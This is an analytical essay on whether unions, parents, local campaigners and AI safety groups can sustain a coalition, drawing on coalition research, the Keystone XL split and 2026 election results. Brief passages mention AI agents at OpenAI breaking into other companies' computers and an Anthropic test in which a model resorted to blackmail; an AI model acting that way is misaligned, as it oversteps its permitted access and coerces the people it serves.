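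The New York primary gave sceptical allies a concrete reason to doubt the safety groups. These groups spent $19 million backing Bores, who did not support a moratorium on data centres, and he lost to Lasher, who did. They had a good reason to choose Bores, since he wrote the RAISE Act. But a campaigner against data centres could fairly ask whether groups with an AI company's money would ever have backed Lasher.

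Public First supports some demands that would hurt its donor, Anthropic, such as binding rules for frontier companies. A pause is a harder test of its independence, because Amodei rejects one. If Public First declines to support candidates who want a pause, outsiders won't know whether it is following its own judgement or its donor's.

The best defence of the money is that unions and parents' groups can't match the industry without it. Andreessen's gift to Leading the Future was 125 times the $200,000 from Guardrails Alliance's largest individual donor. Unions have more to spend than that, but they also have to pay for campaigns on wages, health care and their members' other needs. Bereaved parents have hardly any money.

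The results weaken this defence a little, since Bores lost with twice his opponents' money and Leading the Future lost with plenty of money left over. But a super PAC can be effective without winning races. White says much of the cryptocurrency groups' influence in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. A state legislator thinking about an AI bill may remember that Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, and may be braver if someone is likely to spend as much on the other side. Donors would protect a legislator who writes a labour bill only if they cared about labour bills, and safety donors have not yet shown that they do.

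Safety advocates also need their allies. Alex McCoy recruits left-wing allies for Humans First, even though the group claims to speak for Trump's base. He told Transformer that safety advocates will never have more power than the industry's money unless they ally with groups that have power of their own. Anthropic can pay for advertisements, but it can't bring in millions of union members or a mother whose child has died.

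The donors' strategies may divide the allies more than the source of their money does. Public First wants both parties to support AI safety, and four of the five Republicans it helped have just lost. Tomorrow Together wants AI safety to be a Democratic issue, and all six of its targets have just lost. Democratic donors will probably prefer the second approach for 2028. But until January 2029, overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats can't reach that without Republican votes, and Republicans will be less willing to help if AI safety has become a Democratic cause.

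## Can groups that disagree about AI's future hold to one programme?

A union leader and a Republican senator can support the same AI law while expecting opposite things from the technology. Their joint support is harder to sustain once events prove one of them wrong or somebody offers one of them a better deal. Some demands are much more likely than others to keep both sides' support when this happens.

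### Agreeing on a law without agreeing why

*Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how people in a legal dispute often agree on the result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. The law professor Cass Sunstein coined the term "incompletely theorised agreement" for this. When people get stuck on an abstraction, they move to something more particular. For example, three judges might all order a company to compensate a customer, one to deter other companies, another to be fair to the customer and the third to follow precedent.

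People can also agree on an abstraction and leave the particulars for later. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, gives freedom of speech as an example and thinks constitutions depend on such agreements. Most of the Pro-Human AI Declaration's 33 principles are abstract in this way. A bill has to settle more of the particulars because somebody must enforce it.

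Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. They thought researchers concerned with present harms and those concerned with the distant future could work together when their disagreement looks intractable and a practical problem is urgent. They suggested four areas: norms for research that people could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and systems that covertly shape what people think. Limits on such systems could appeal both to someone who fears manipulation by advertisers and to someone who fears that a future regime could use AI to make its values permanent.

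The problem is more urgent than it was in 2021, but the disagreement is easier to resolve because better measurements have settled part of the argument about what AI can do. Allies therefore have less excuse for never discussing their disagreement.

Stix and Maas also cite two historical cases. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited these missiles. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in 2003 and may have lost a chance to influence policy. These cases illustrate the argument more than they prove it, and the scientists had much more in common than an electrician and an AI safety researcher do.

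Stix and Maas admit that such agreements have three weaknesses. They can be brittle, because people who have never discussed their reasons don't know where their agreement ends. Suppose parents and safety advocates win a law on testing, and a new model proves safe for teenagers but very good at breaking into computers. The parents may be satisfied while the safety advocates are alarmed. An early agreement can also end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. And a carelessly worded one may commit everybody to "responsible AI" without requiring any particular test.

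### When a shared word hides different aims

People with different aims can also unite in a less healthy way, around a word that brings them together because each of them attaches a different meaning to it. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, introduced the term "conflationary alliance" for this in 2023, in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*.

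Critch had spent about ten years informally asking people, mostly academics, what they meant by "consciousness". Some meant introspection, some meant being awake, and others meant sensing where their body was. Nearly all thought consciousness was valuable, and most seemed surprised when he told them what others had said. He took few notes and reported the answers from memory, so the interviews are weak evidence about consciousness. His idea about alliances doesn't depend on them.

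He argues that the confusion makes such an alliance grow, since each extra meaning brings in more people. Its members then resist a clear definition, deliberately or out of habit, because it would split them into smaller groups. He suggests in *Conflationary Alliances* that "safety" may be such a word.

"Human control" is another candidate. To a safety advocate it means that people can correct a powerful system or switch it off. A warehouse worker may want a human manager to decide whether she keeps her job, and a populist may want voters to have more power than technology billionaires. All three can cheer the phrase at a rally. But if Congress let a regulator shut down dangerous models and, in exchange, stopped states from limiting automated firing, the safety advocate would get the human control he wants while the warehouse worker lost hers.

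Allies can find out whether they agree on a policy or only on a vague term by drafting a bill that specifies the tests, who runs them and the penalty, and seeing who still supports it. If they all do, their different motives don't matter much.

When people mean different things by a term, Critch himself says so openly and says that all of those meanings deserve attention. Such differences need not shrink an alliance. In their research review *Social movement coalitions*, Van Dyke and Amos (2017) describe a campaign against adulterated food in the late nineteenth century. Western farmers blamed big business in the East, temperance campaigners thought impure food led people to drink, and a consumers' league argued that women had a duty to protect the household. Jeffrey Haydu, who studied the campaign, concluded that these different interpretations helped broaden the coalition. The campaigners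 could disagree about why adulterated food mattered because they all wanted to act against it.

### Three views of AI and work

Forecasts about jobs are a good test of whether AI's critics can agree on policy without agreeing on the future. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, sorts these forecasts into three groups. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace much white-collar labour within about a decade. The "patient" expect gradual change over several decades. The "excited" expect AI to create more opportunities for workers than it destroys.

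According to Tawil, the alarmed and the patient disagree about how fast AI will improve and spread, and about how many new jobs it will create. In March 2026 both groups could cite impressive evidence about AI's abilities. On a sample of 220 professional tasks from an OpenAI test, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a human's 83% of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects that would take a person several days, the best system matched the human standard only 4.17% of the time. Newer models have since replaced both systems, but the gap shows how much a forecast can depend on the kind of work tested.

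Whether AI will create new jobs is harder to settle by testing it. Finnish firms that adopted industrial automation between 1994 and 2018 increased employment by 23%, according to one study Tawil cites, because they used the machines to make new products. But hand-weavers in the early nineteenth century lost work and wages to the mechanised loom. Tawil thinks much depends on whether firms respond to rising productivity by moving workers to more valuable tasks or by dismissing them. A union contract can influence that decision, so even people excited about AI have some reason to support bargaining over it.

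Tawil recommends two policies that people in all three groups could accept. One is to collect better data on how employers use AI, perhaps from AI developers and payroll companies. The other is to try out short training courses and wage insurance, which gives cash to people who lose a job and have to take a worse-paid one. Better data would be useful whatever happens. But if the alarmed are right, many people who lose their jobs won't find another, so they won't qualify for wage insurance.

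### Eight demands under three forecasts

We can apply the same test to eight demands from the movements critical of AI. The table uses slightly different forecasts from Tawil's, because a programme also has to deal with dangers outside work. In the first forecast, AI stays roughly as capable as it was in late 2026. This looks unlikely on technical grounds, but a financial crash could cause it by cutting off money for computers. In the second, AI improves steadily and takes decades to change society. In the third, it reaches superintelligence within a few years.

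| Demand | AI stalls | Steady change | Rapid progress to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Liability for harm** | Yes, for families and patients hurt by faulty systems | Yes, for them and for businesses that rely on AI | Partly, for safety advocates. It discourages carelessness, but no company could pay for a catastrophe |
| **Outside testing** | Yes, for parents, and for buyers who suspect exaggerated claims | Yes, for nearly everyone | Yes, above all for safety advocates, if testers see unreleased models and somebody can stop one that fails |
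| **Whistle-blower protection** | Yes, for staff and investors who suspect hype | Yes, for nurses and others who see AI cause harm at work | Yes, for safety advocates, because employees may see the danger first |
| **Human review of decisions about workers** | Yes, for workers whom bad software misjudges | Yes, for workers, though reviewers may start to approve everything | Only for a while, for workers who still have jobs |
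| **Bargaining over AI** | Yes, for unions that face surveillance and heavier workloads | Yes, for unions, whose members can still strike effectively | Yes for unions that win lasting terms early; little use once employers can do without their members |
| **Children's protections** | Yes, for parents | Yes, for parents | Yes, for parents, though they barely reduce the larger danger |
| **Data-centre moratorium** | Yes, for residents, though a crash might stop construction anyway | For some residents, but others would prefer better terms, and the building trades would lose work | Yes, for safety advocates, if it is national and hard to evade |
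| **Ban on superintelligence** | Of little use to anyone, and of little cost to sceptics if the wording is narrow | As insurance, for safety advocates. A broad ban would cost patients and businesses useful systems | Yes, for anyone who wants people to stay in control, if it applies early enough |

Liability, outside testing, whistle-blower protection and protections for children make sense under every view of AI's future considered here, although liability is weak against the worst dangers. A coalition could support these four measures for years without its members agreeing about AI's future. Stix and Maas recommend roughly this kind of rule, which doesn't assume that AI will advance but remains useful if it does.

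But a programme of only these four would leave out what several movements want most, including both of the unions' workplace demands and a ban on superintelligence. Someone who expects superintelligence in three years would think it far too weak.

Unions and safety advocates could treat each other's demands as insurance against being wrong about AI's future. Suppose a union leader thinks there is a one in ten chance that superintelligence will arrive within a decade. A carefully worded ban would do her members very little harm if it doesn't, so she can support the ban without sharing the safety advocates' forecast. A safety advocate who is fairly sure of rapid progress might also be wrong. In that case, people will live with steadily improving AI for decades, and bargaining rights will matter a great deal. But safety groups could lose some conservative allies by supporting those rights.

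A data-centre moratorium is much harder to trade in this way, because construction unions would lose work under every forecast except a crash, in which case they would lose it anyway.

The wording of each demand also matters. A demand for "outside testing" could unite groups that want auditors to look for different things, such as racial bias, encouragement of suicide or help with biological weapons. An auditor with three months and a small staff can't examine all of these thoroughly. Unless the law lists and funds each test, the allies will argue after it passes, when the regulator decides which tests to leave out.

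### What keeps coalitions together

A coalition needs trust between its members as well as sound demands. Van Dyke and Amos found five things that help coalitions form: personal ties, suitable organisations, compatible beliefs, political threats or opportunities, and resources. They particularly emphasise "bridge builders", people with connections in more than one movement. AI's critics started with very few of them, as Bracy discovered in New Orleans. Groups that work on several issues, such as Encode, can also connect movements.

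A loose or temporary alliance needs much less agreement in beliefs than one whose members attend the same meetings and plan a joint strategy. For AI's critics, this favours separate coalitions for particular bills over a permanent organisation that has to take a position on everything.

A common threat can help groups overcome their differences, but their alliance may not outlast the threat. One American antiwar coalition dissolved after Democrats won the White House, because many Democratic protesters had seen Republican leadership as the problem. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which may make federal preemption seem less threatening. That would weaken one of the main reasons AI's critics have worked together. The threat won't disappear, though, because President Trump can still sue the states.

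When one partner has much more money, the other can feel pressure to change its message to win support. The Ogoni people of Nigeria played down their main demand, indigenous rights and autonomy, and emphasised pollution and economic exploitation to win support from groups such as Greenpeace and Amnesty International. Bereaved parents or local campaigners who work with well-funded safety groups could come under similar pressure to focus on the issues their partners care about.

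Coalitions last longer when their members develop trust and a commitment to the coalition itself. One alliance of unions and community groups benefited when the community groups let the unions represent workers. Safety advocates could likewise let unions decide which workplace clauses can be given up. An interfaith coalition held sessions where ordinary supporters questioned the people who had acted on their behalf. Similar sessions might have stopped Common Sense Media from negotiating with OpenAI without the groups that had lobbied beside it, or at least made it explain its decision sooner.

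An issue that allies have ignored can become impossible to ignore. Feminists for Life, which opposes abortion, had worked with the National Organization for Women on the Equal Rights Amendment and on violence against women. After the Supreme Court's *Roe v. Wade* ruling made abortion central to feminism, the group had increasing difficulty finding partners. China could become such an issue for AI's critics, since Bernie Sanders wants a treaty and Steve Bannon wants a quarantine.

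Van Dyke and Amos say few scholars have studied why coalitions succeed, and surprisingly few have studied right-wing ones. Existing research therefore offers little guidance on whether unions can work with Bannon's followers for long.

### Teamsters and turtles

Unions and environmentalists have tried for decades to form the kind of coalition AI's critics are now attempting. Their most famous joint action was a protest against the World Trade Organization's meeting in Seattle in November 1999. Unions feared freer trade would send jobs abroad, and environmentalists feared it would weaken pollution rules. A protester in a sea turtle costume reportedly called "Turtles love Teamsters" to a group of truck drivers, who returned the compliment.

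Gould, Lewis and Roberts (2004), in *Blue-Green Coalitions*, found very little direct cooperation between unions and the large environmental organisations, less than this story suggests. Unions paid for most of the protest but mainly held their own rallies, where speakers talked about wages and sweatshops, while environmentalists talked about logging and endangered species. The marches properly joined only when the police attacked both.

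Eighteen months after the Seattle protests, unions and environmentalists were fighting over energy. Vice-President Dick Cheney invited union leaders to the White House and asked them to support oil drilling in an Arctic wildlife refuge and thousands of new power plants. Unions also lobbied against stricter fuel standards for cars and against the Kyoto treaty on climate change. Gould and his co-authors call the Seattle alliance a "marriage of convenience" against something both sides already opposed. The 99 to 1 Senate vote against a moratorium on state AI laws could be described the same way.

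They blame environmentalists for much of the trouble. Unions had often supported environmental causes, but environmentalists did little about plant closures or falling wages and still expected unions to back the whole green agenda. Safety advocates risk the same complaint from unions unless they start lobbying for labour bills.

People still disagree about what the Seattle coalition achieved. Ten years later, The Nation's *Labor's Legacy*, written from the labour side, acknowledged defeats over trade with China and Central America, but said politicians had stopped treating labour and the environment as matters for "side agreements". Crosscut's *In Seattle's WTO protests, the seeds of today's anti-globalist nationalism* (2019) judged that the coalition had fractured and that conservative opponents of free trade had gained influence. Left-wing critics of AI who share a stage with right-wing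 populists have reason to worry about this outcome, because a cause can succeed and leave some of its early supporters with little say.

### Why the Laborers left over Keystone XL

The BlueGreen Alliance was a more serious attempt at cooperation. The leaders of the steelworkers' union and the Sierra Club, a large environmental organisation, founded it in 2006 to campaign for unionised jobs that were good for the environment. The Laborers' International Union of North America (LIUNA), a major construction union, joined in 2008. A few months later its president, Terry O'Sullivan, complained that corporations had forced workers to choose between jobs and the earth.

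O'Sullivan chose jobs in January 2012, when LIUNA left the BlueGreen Alliance over Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline to carry oil from Canada's tar sands towards refineries on the Gulf of Mexico. President Obama's administration had refused the pipeline a permit, and six unions had joined environmental groups in supporting the decision, according to Common Dreams' *Dirty vs. Green Jobs* (2012). O'Sullivan called the pipeline's opponents "job killers" and said that unions whose members had nothing to gain or lose had helped to stop it.

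The journalist Sarah Laskow points out that the BlueGreen Alliance itself had taken no position on the pipeline (*Labor Pains, Evergreen*), and O'Sullivan praised its director. The partnership still broke down, because LIUNA objected to what other members had said outside it. Leaving data centres out of a joint declaration therefore wouldn't be enough to prevent such fights among AI's critics. They would also need to agree on what members may say and do about data centres under their own names.

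LIUNA had strong reasons to be angry. LIUNA (2012) put unemployment in construction at 16%, with 1.3 million people out of work. Opponents of the pipeline repeatedly pointed out that it would create few permanent jobs, 35 by one count. LIUNA's legislative director told Laskow that its members always move from one temporary job to the next, and need enough hours to qualify for health insurance. People who dismiss data-centre jobs as temporary are likely to cause the same offence.

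The AFL-CIO looked for a compromise on Keystone XL. Its president, Richard Trumka, resisted pressure from LIUNA, the electricians and the Teamsters to endorse the pipeline outright, according to LAWCHA (2013), an association of labour historians. In 2013 the federation's leaders supported pipelines in general without naming Keystone XL.

The BlueGreen Alliance survived, and several construction unions now belong to it, including the plumbers, painters and bricklayers. People's World's *BlueGreen Alliance celebrates 20 years and tackles Trump impact* (2026) credits it with helping to win union-friendly labour agreements for most federally funded construction under President Biden, although Trump has since undone much of the wider programme. LIUNA, an important member, left fourteen years ago and has not rejoined, but its absence didn't stop the others from winning laws.

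### Is the data-centre dispute another Keystone XL?

The building trades' alliance with AI companies resembles their earlier alliance with the oil industry in several ways. In 2009 the building trades formed a committee with the oil and gas industry to promote its projects, and in 2026 several of them joined OpenAI and Blackstone in the American Infrastructure Alliance. Sean Sweeney of Cornell University said that unions were probably "the only social ally" the oil industry had, and AI companies have almost as few allies. LIUNA argued in 2012 that Canada would develop the tar sands with or without the Keystone XL pipeline, and supporters of data centres now argue similarly that a blocked project will go elsewhere. LIUNA has also opposed a ban again, saying in August that moratoriums on data centres "are not the answer".

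One big difference from the Keystone XL dispute is that, as the labour researcher Todd Vachon pointed out, the technology itself threatens other unions' members. O'Sullivan could say that the unions against Keystone XL had no jobs at stake, but the Teamsters do. Arthur Wheaton, a labour specialist at Cornell, told Bomey that one union may gain where another loses. This makes the dispute more bitter and AFL-CIO neutrality harder to maintain. It also gives safety advocates and local campaigners more potential allies inside the labour movement than environmentalists had in 2012.

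Construction workers are also in a stronger position. A boilermakers' branch in Pennsylvania that had recruited no apprentices for four years was assembling a class of more than 200 by May 2026 and needed more, according to Fortune (2026). Unions whose members are in demand can be choosier about projects than unions with 16% unemployment. But part of this demand comes from the data-centre boom, so a national ban could quickly put these unions back in LIUNA's old position.

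For now, the building trades also have good reason to compromise, because even friendly politicians have begun to stop projects, and leaving a coalition with AI's critics would not protect construction workers from such decisions. Nichols reports that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, who once promoted data centres, halted approvals for new ones in August. New York's Democratic governor had already ordered a pause despite contractors' objections, as Thibault (2026) reports in *New York contractors decry state’s data center moratorium, the nation’s first*.

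Conditions on data centres are a more promising basis for agreement than a ban. LIUNA wants developers to sign labour agreements, hire locally, save water, tell communities more about their plans and protect residents from higher electricity bills. NABTU (2026) backed a Senate bill that would set standards for workers who build data centres. Many residents could accept most of these conditions. Reynolds (2026) reports in *Some Nevada unions love data centers* that some unions in the state want more data centres and others want a moratorium, but that the disagreement had not caused major splits by October.

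Safety advocates would gain less from such conditions, and they have no obvious jobs to offer in place of data centres. Environmentalists could point to wind farms and public transport, but the labour campaigner Joe Uehlein still told Laskow that their movement needed its own jobs programme, with jobs that already existed. He thought a pipe fitter would be just as happy rebuilding the country's water systems as building a pipeline. Before asking electricians to support a moratorium, AI's critics could lobby for public money to repair water pipes and power lines.

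## Should safety advocates join a broad popular movement?

Some safety advocates think their field should stay out of popular politics. The policy writer Anton Leicht argued this in detail in September 2025. At the time, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known people warning about superintelligence, were about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a general audience, and PauseAI's protests were getting national coverage in Britain. Leicht thought the effort to build a mass movement was well funded, likely to attract followers and likely to do more harm than good.

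Transformer collected several replies in the spring of 2026. Fifteen months after Leicht's essay, we can roughly test his predictions, although AI changed so much in that time that campaigners deserve only part of the credit or blame for the outcome.

### Demands that go out of date

Leicht notes that nobody yet knows which laws would make advanced AI safe. The best rule depends on things that keep changing, such as how good Chinese models are and whether companies gain more by training a model for longer or by giving it more computing power when it answers. A movement can't change its demands as quickly as a small group of experts can change its advice, because people joined it for a particular demand and may see a new one as a betrayal. Britain's campaign to leave the European Union united very different people behind one goal, but Leicht says its leaders could not easily transfer that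 support to another issue.

He also argues that nobody can see progress on AI safety. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and show that they are still pursuing the same aim. There is no such count for the risk of extinction. Some apparent victories could make things worse. For example, a company might stop releasing its strongest models but keep using them internally, where outsiders can't examine them.

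Cathy Rogers, a consultant with Social Change Lab, which studies protest, told Transformer that climate campaigners have coped with a similar variety of demands. Some run local campaigns, others buy shares in energy companies to pressure managers, and all want to slow global heating. But her example partly supports Leicht, because climate campaigners can track global temperature, and he says AI safety lacks that kind of measure.

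The record is mixed. The Sanders-Casar bill has the kind of fixed computing threshold that Leicht warned about. But its sponsors rewrote their definition of superintelligence within weeks, and Casar was proposing a narrower bill by November, so politicians who lead a popular cause can change course fairly quickly. The public demand to ban superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe contains no technical threshold and hasn't gone out of date.

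Incident reports may also give campaigners some way to judge whether their laws are working. California already requires frontier AI companies to report serious incidents, and New York will from January 2027. The numbers will be hard to interpret, since a rise could mean more danger or just better reporting.

### Did other causes take over?

Leicht argues that a safety movement would have to appeal to fears about jobs, inequality and the environment to attract enough people. Because these subjects are easier to campaign on, they would gradually become the movement's main concerns. Politicians could then satisfy it with a popular law that regulates AI but does little about the worst dangers. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, was similarly worried. He told Transformer that people with a poor understanding of the issues would overwhelm the safety advocates, and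 gave the argument over data centres' water use as an example.

John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, wants to talk about all these subjects anyway. Existential risk is his main concern, but he thinks "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". The Transformer article describes a family in Ohio as an example. The father is uneasy about AI at his office, a teenager spends hours on ChatGPT, a daughter wants to leave college to work in construction, and a data centre is going up behind the local school. Sherman wants safety advocates to run "full speed ahead" towards people with worries like these, and says those who refuse are "not getting anywhere".

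Alex McCoy, who recruits left-wing allies for Humans First, argues on more political grounds that Congress will pass laws on AI one way or another, and that the organised groups that take part will decide what is in them. Existential risk has never been on the agenda, so other causes can hardly displace it, and it already comes last when pollsters ask people to rank their worries about AI.

So far, safety advocates have kept their demand on superintelligence while working with allies. The Pro-Human AI Declaration includes a conditional ban alongside its clauses on children and concentrated power. Sanders, who has spent most of his career on wages and health care, met Yudkowsky and Soares at their Berkeley offices in February and introduced a bill to ban superintelligence seven months later. Randi Weingarten, a teachers' union leader, now wants a pause on the most dangerous systems. In these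 cases, safety advocates influenced people with other causes, whereas Leicht expected those people to change what safety advocates ask for.

Other causes have won more, however. Hundreds of counties and towns have restricted data centres and California has protected children from chatbots, while the federal ban on superintelligence is still only a bill. But most of those victories were won by people who would never have campaigned about superintelligence, so they don't show that other causes displaced safety campaigning. New York and Illinois passed safety laws for frontier companies in the same period, and bereaved parents lobbied for New York's law.

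Leicht's prediction covers the period up to the 2028 presidential election, so it could still come true. The danger will be greatest if a president signs one popular AI law, such as one on electricity bills, and Congress decides it has dealt with AI.

### Does organised support look fake?

Politicians care about a small protest group because it may represent many more voters who share its views. Leicht points out that the group stops being evidence of wider public feeling if donors recruited and trained the protesters. He thinks senators rejected the moratorium on state AI laws because the public opposition looked genuine. If safety donors had already been building a movement on the populist right, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed the phone calls opposing it as paid for. Politicians might then start to discount spontaneous anger too.

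Safety groups have since openly spent money on reaching the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme that required video makers to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on content about AI safety. ControlAI, a British group, sponsored an episode of the science channel SciShow that got 1.8 million views, compared with about 8,000 for all the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and early 2026. The sponsorship evidently didn't persuade Hank Green, who makes SciShow and said afterwards that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

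Opponents reacted much as Leicht had predicted. David Sacks, who used to lead AI policy at the White House and has since launched his own AI super PAC, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. But this doesn't account for much of the backlash. Few of the people who voted against data centres in small Ohio towns did so because of sponsored videos about extinction, and the industry's candidates were still losing in November.

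A union is also much harder to accuse of being manufactured, because its members pay dues and elect their leaders. A safety group worried about this accusation therefore has more reason to work with organisations that existed before its donors took an interest than to found new ones with ordinary-sounding names.

### Would a left-wing alliance lose the Republicans?

PauseAI's American branch wants a large movement but shares some of Leicht's worries about politics. Its organising director, Felix de Simone, told Transformer that climate change became a partisan issue in the United States and that "we need to avoid this outcome at all costs". McCoy's allies on the left mostly want to restrain billionaires and strengthen workers, and many Republican politicians oppose at least the second goal.

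Voters are not the main problem. Supporters of the two parties had become similarly wary of AI by September 2025, after years in which Republicans were warier, according to Pew Research Center data cited by the technology newsletter Newcomer. Republican officials have also been willing to act. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 were Republicans, and their complaint covered rogue models as well as harm to teenagers.

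National politics is less encouraging. The main bill on superintelligence comes from two of the most left-wing members of Congress, and most of the Republicans whom safety donors supported in November lost. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer in April that money from the opposing camps had already polarised the field and that the Trump administration was pushing back against anything called AI safety.

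Safety advocates can limit this risk by supporting individual bills rather than joining organisations with broad platforms. Supporting a union's bill on automated firing may annoy some Republicans for a few months, but if safety advocates join an organisation that also takes positions on immigration, taxes and policing, they will probably lose most Republicans for good.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

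Leicht feared above all that extreme members of a movement would discredit the experts. On 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside the company's headquarters. Prosecutors say he threatened to burn down the building and kill everyone inside, and was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and also faces federal charges. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

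The suspect had loose connections to the safety movement. He had written online about existential risk, and had reportedly posted 34 messages over a couple of years on PauseAI's Discord server, a chat forum that anyone can join. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". It and another protest group, Stop AI, had also condemned violence in late 2025, when OpenAI locked down its offices over a threat that somebody in Stop AI had allegedly made. PauseAI doesn't allow its members to break the law, even peacefully.

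Opponents still blamed the wider movement. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said incendiary language from "doomers" was responsible. Opponents could cite Sherman, who had said on a podcast that people ought to respond to the AI race by marching on the companies' labs to "burn them down". The Center for AI Safety had hired him as its director of public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips of the podcast surfaced. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the companies' work down.

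Transformer drew a different lesson from the attack, arguing that a movement gives angry people something useful to do. Many people who celebrated the attack on social media disliked rich technology executives and had no interest in superintelligence. The article also notes that decades of alarming talk about the climate haven't led to many attacks on oil executives. The argument is plausible, but we can't tell from one case whether more organising would have prevented the attack. If the lawyer is right about psychosis, a better-run campaign might have made no difference.

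The attack doesn't seem to have reduced support for regulation. The Annenberg centre surveyed Americans a couple of months before the attack and a few months after it, and both times about two-thirds thought the government had done too little.

### Do radical protesters help or harm moderates?

Social scientists call the most confrontational part of a movement its "radical flank". A radical flank might make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or make everyone in the movement look dangerous. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people.

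In the larger experiment, participants first read about a climate group. Some read that it held peaceful marches and public talks, and others that it damaged fossil-fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. The researchers also varied the group's aim, which was either to phase out fossil fuels in homes and cars over 15 years or to end all fossil-fuel use within one year. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group that lobbied governments and demonstrated peacefully.

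Support for the moderate group averaged 73 out of 100 among people who had just read about stone-throwing and 69 among those who had read about marches. Willingness to sign its petition or attend an event rose from 49 to 53. Both effects are small, about a seventh of the typical variation between people's answers. The group that threw stones lost a lot of support.

In the experiment, the first group's aims made no significant difference to support for the second. Only extreme tactics by the first group increased that support, and PauseAI rules out such tactics. The result therefore doesn't support the hope, held by some safety advocates, that demanding a complete ban on superintelligence will make modest safety laws look moderate.

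Simpson and his co-authors also explain why their results may be too favourable. Their participants read about the two groups one after the other, which makes the contrast easy to see. The researchers suggest that the benefit could shrink or even reverse if opponents persuade the public that radicals and moderates are the same people. Leicht similarly argues that AI safety's moderates can't benefit from radicals, because outsiders hardly know the field and the same donors may pay for both.

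Later studies are less encouraging for radicals. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm et al., 2024) reports two experiments using invented newspaper articles. In the British one, a violent group raised support for peaceful groups in the same movement, but in the American one it only lost support for itself. The paper also reviews studies of real events, including findings that a riot in Barcelona reduced support for an anti-austerity movement and that the Green Party won fewer votes near sites of sabotage by environmentalists.

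People usually read about one protest at a time, without a moderate group for comparison. *Do Words Matter?* (Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma, 2026) recreated this with 1,907 people in Britain, who earned up to £2 by counting zeros and could then give some of it to a climate charity. People who read a hostile report about a protest gave slightly less than those who read a neutral one, but the difference could have been due to chance. This is reassuring for campaigners who expect bad press, though the study was too small to reliably detect differences in donations smaller than about four percentage points.

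Extreme protest may also affect people's opinions of the protesters and of the problem differently. In one study described by Anthropocene Magazine (2025), people who read about extreme climate protests thought less of the group but became more concerned about climate change. The British group Insulate Britain blocked major roads in 2021 and was very unpopular, but Social Change Lab credits it with drawing so much attention to home insulation that more moderate groups could win policy changes.

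These findings can't be applied directly to the attack on Altman's home, because the experiments covered acts such as property damage, stone-throwing and physical harassment, and an alleged attempt to kill someone is much worse. The findings still give moderate groups a practical reason, besides the moral one, to condemn violence quickly and to keep their staff and funding separate from groups that won't condemn it.

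### Has the experts' credibility suffered?

Expert warnings reached more people in 2026 than before. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September with a warning about AI, members of Congress from both parties responded within two days. Fortune (2026) compared this with Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023 and the departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike from OpenAI a year later. All three were better known than Coxon, but there was hardly any public backlash against AI when they left. By September 2026, most Americans had turned against data centres, and many people were receptive to harsh criticism of AI companies.

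This is good but not conclusive evidence for McCoy's view that experts need other people's anger. Coxon also spoke two months after AI agents at OpenAI had broken into other companies' computers, which made his warning easier to believe. Warnings can also get attention without being trusted. The White House still dismisses them, and Anthropic's political spending gives it a more obvious excuse than anything protesters have done.

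A popular movement also tempts people to simplify. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience in Berkeley that his video about an Anthropic experiment had flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder". It then got 10 million views. The murder detail did come from Anthropic's paper, but viewers who later learn that it came from a test might trust the next warning less. Experts who work with video makers could at least insist on checking the title.

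### Choosing whichever fear persuades

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, accuses the industry's critics of bad faith in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026). He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he thinks they are wrong, but he objects to organisations that survey the public to find out which message will turn people against AI. He cites a British group's study, which found that messages about extinction largely failed, those about warfare and the environment worked better, and those about job losses and harm to children moved people to act.

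Ng fears a repeat of what happened to nuclear power. By his account, oil companies spent years spreading fear of it, so countries burned more fossil fuel and millions of people died early from air pollution. The comparison is a fair warning about the harm exaggerated fears can do, but it doesn't show which fears about AI are exaggerated.

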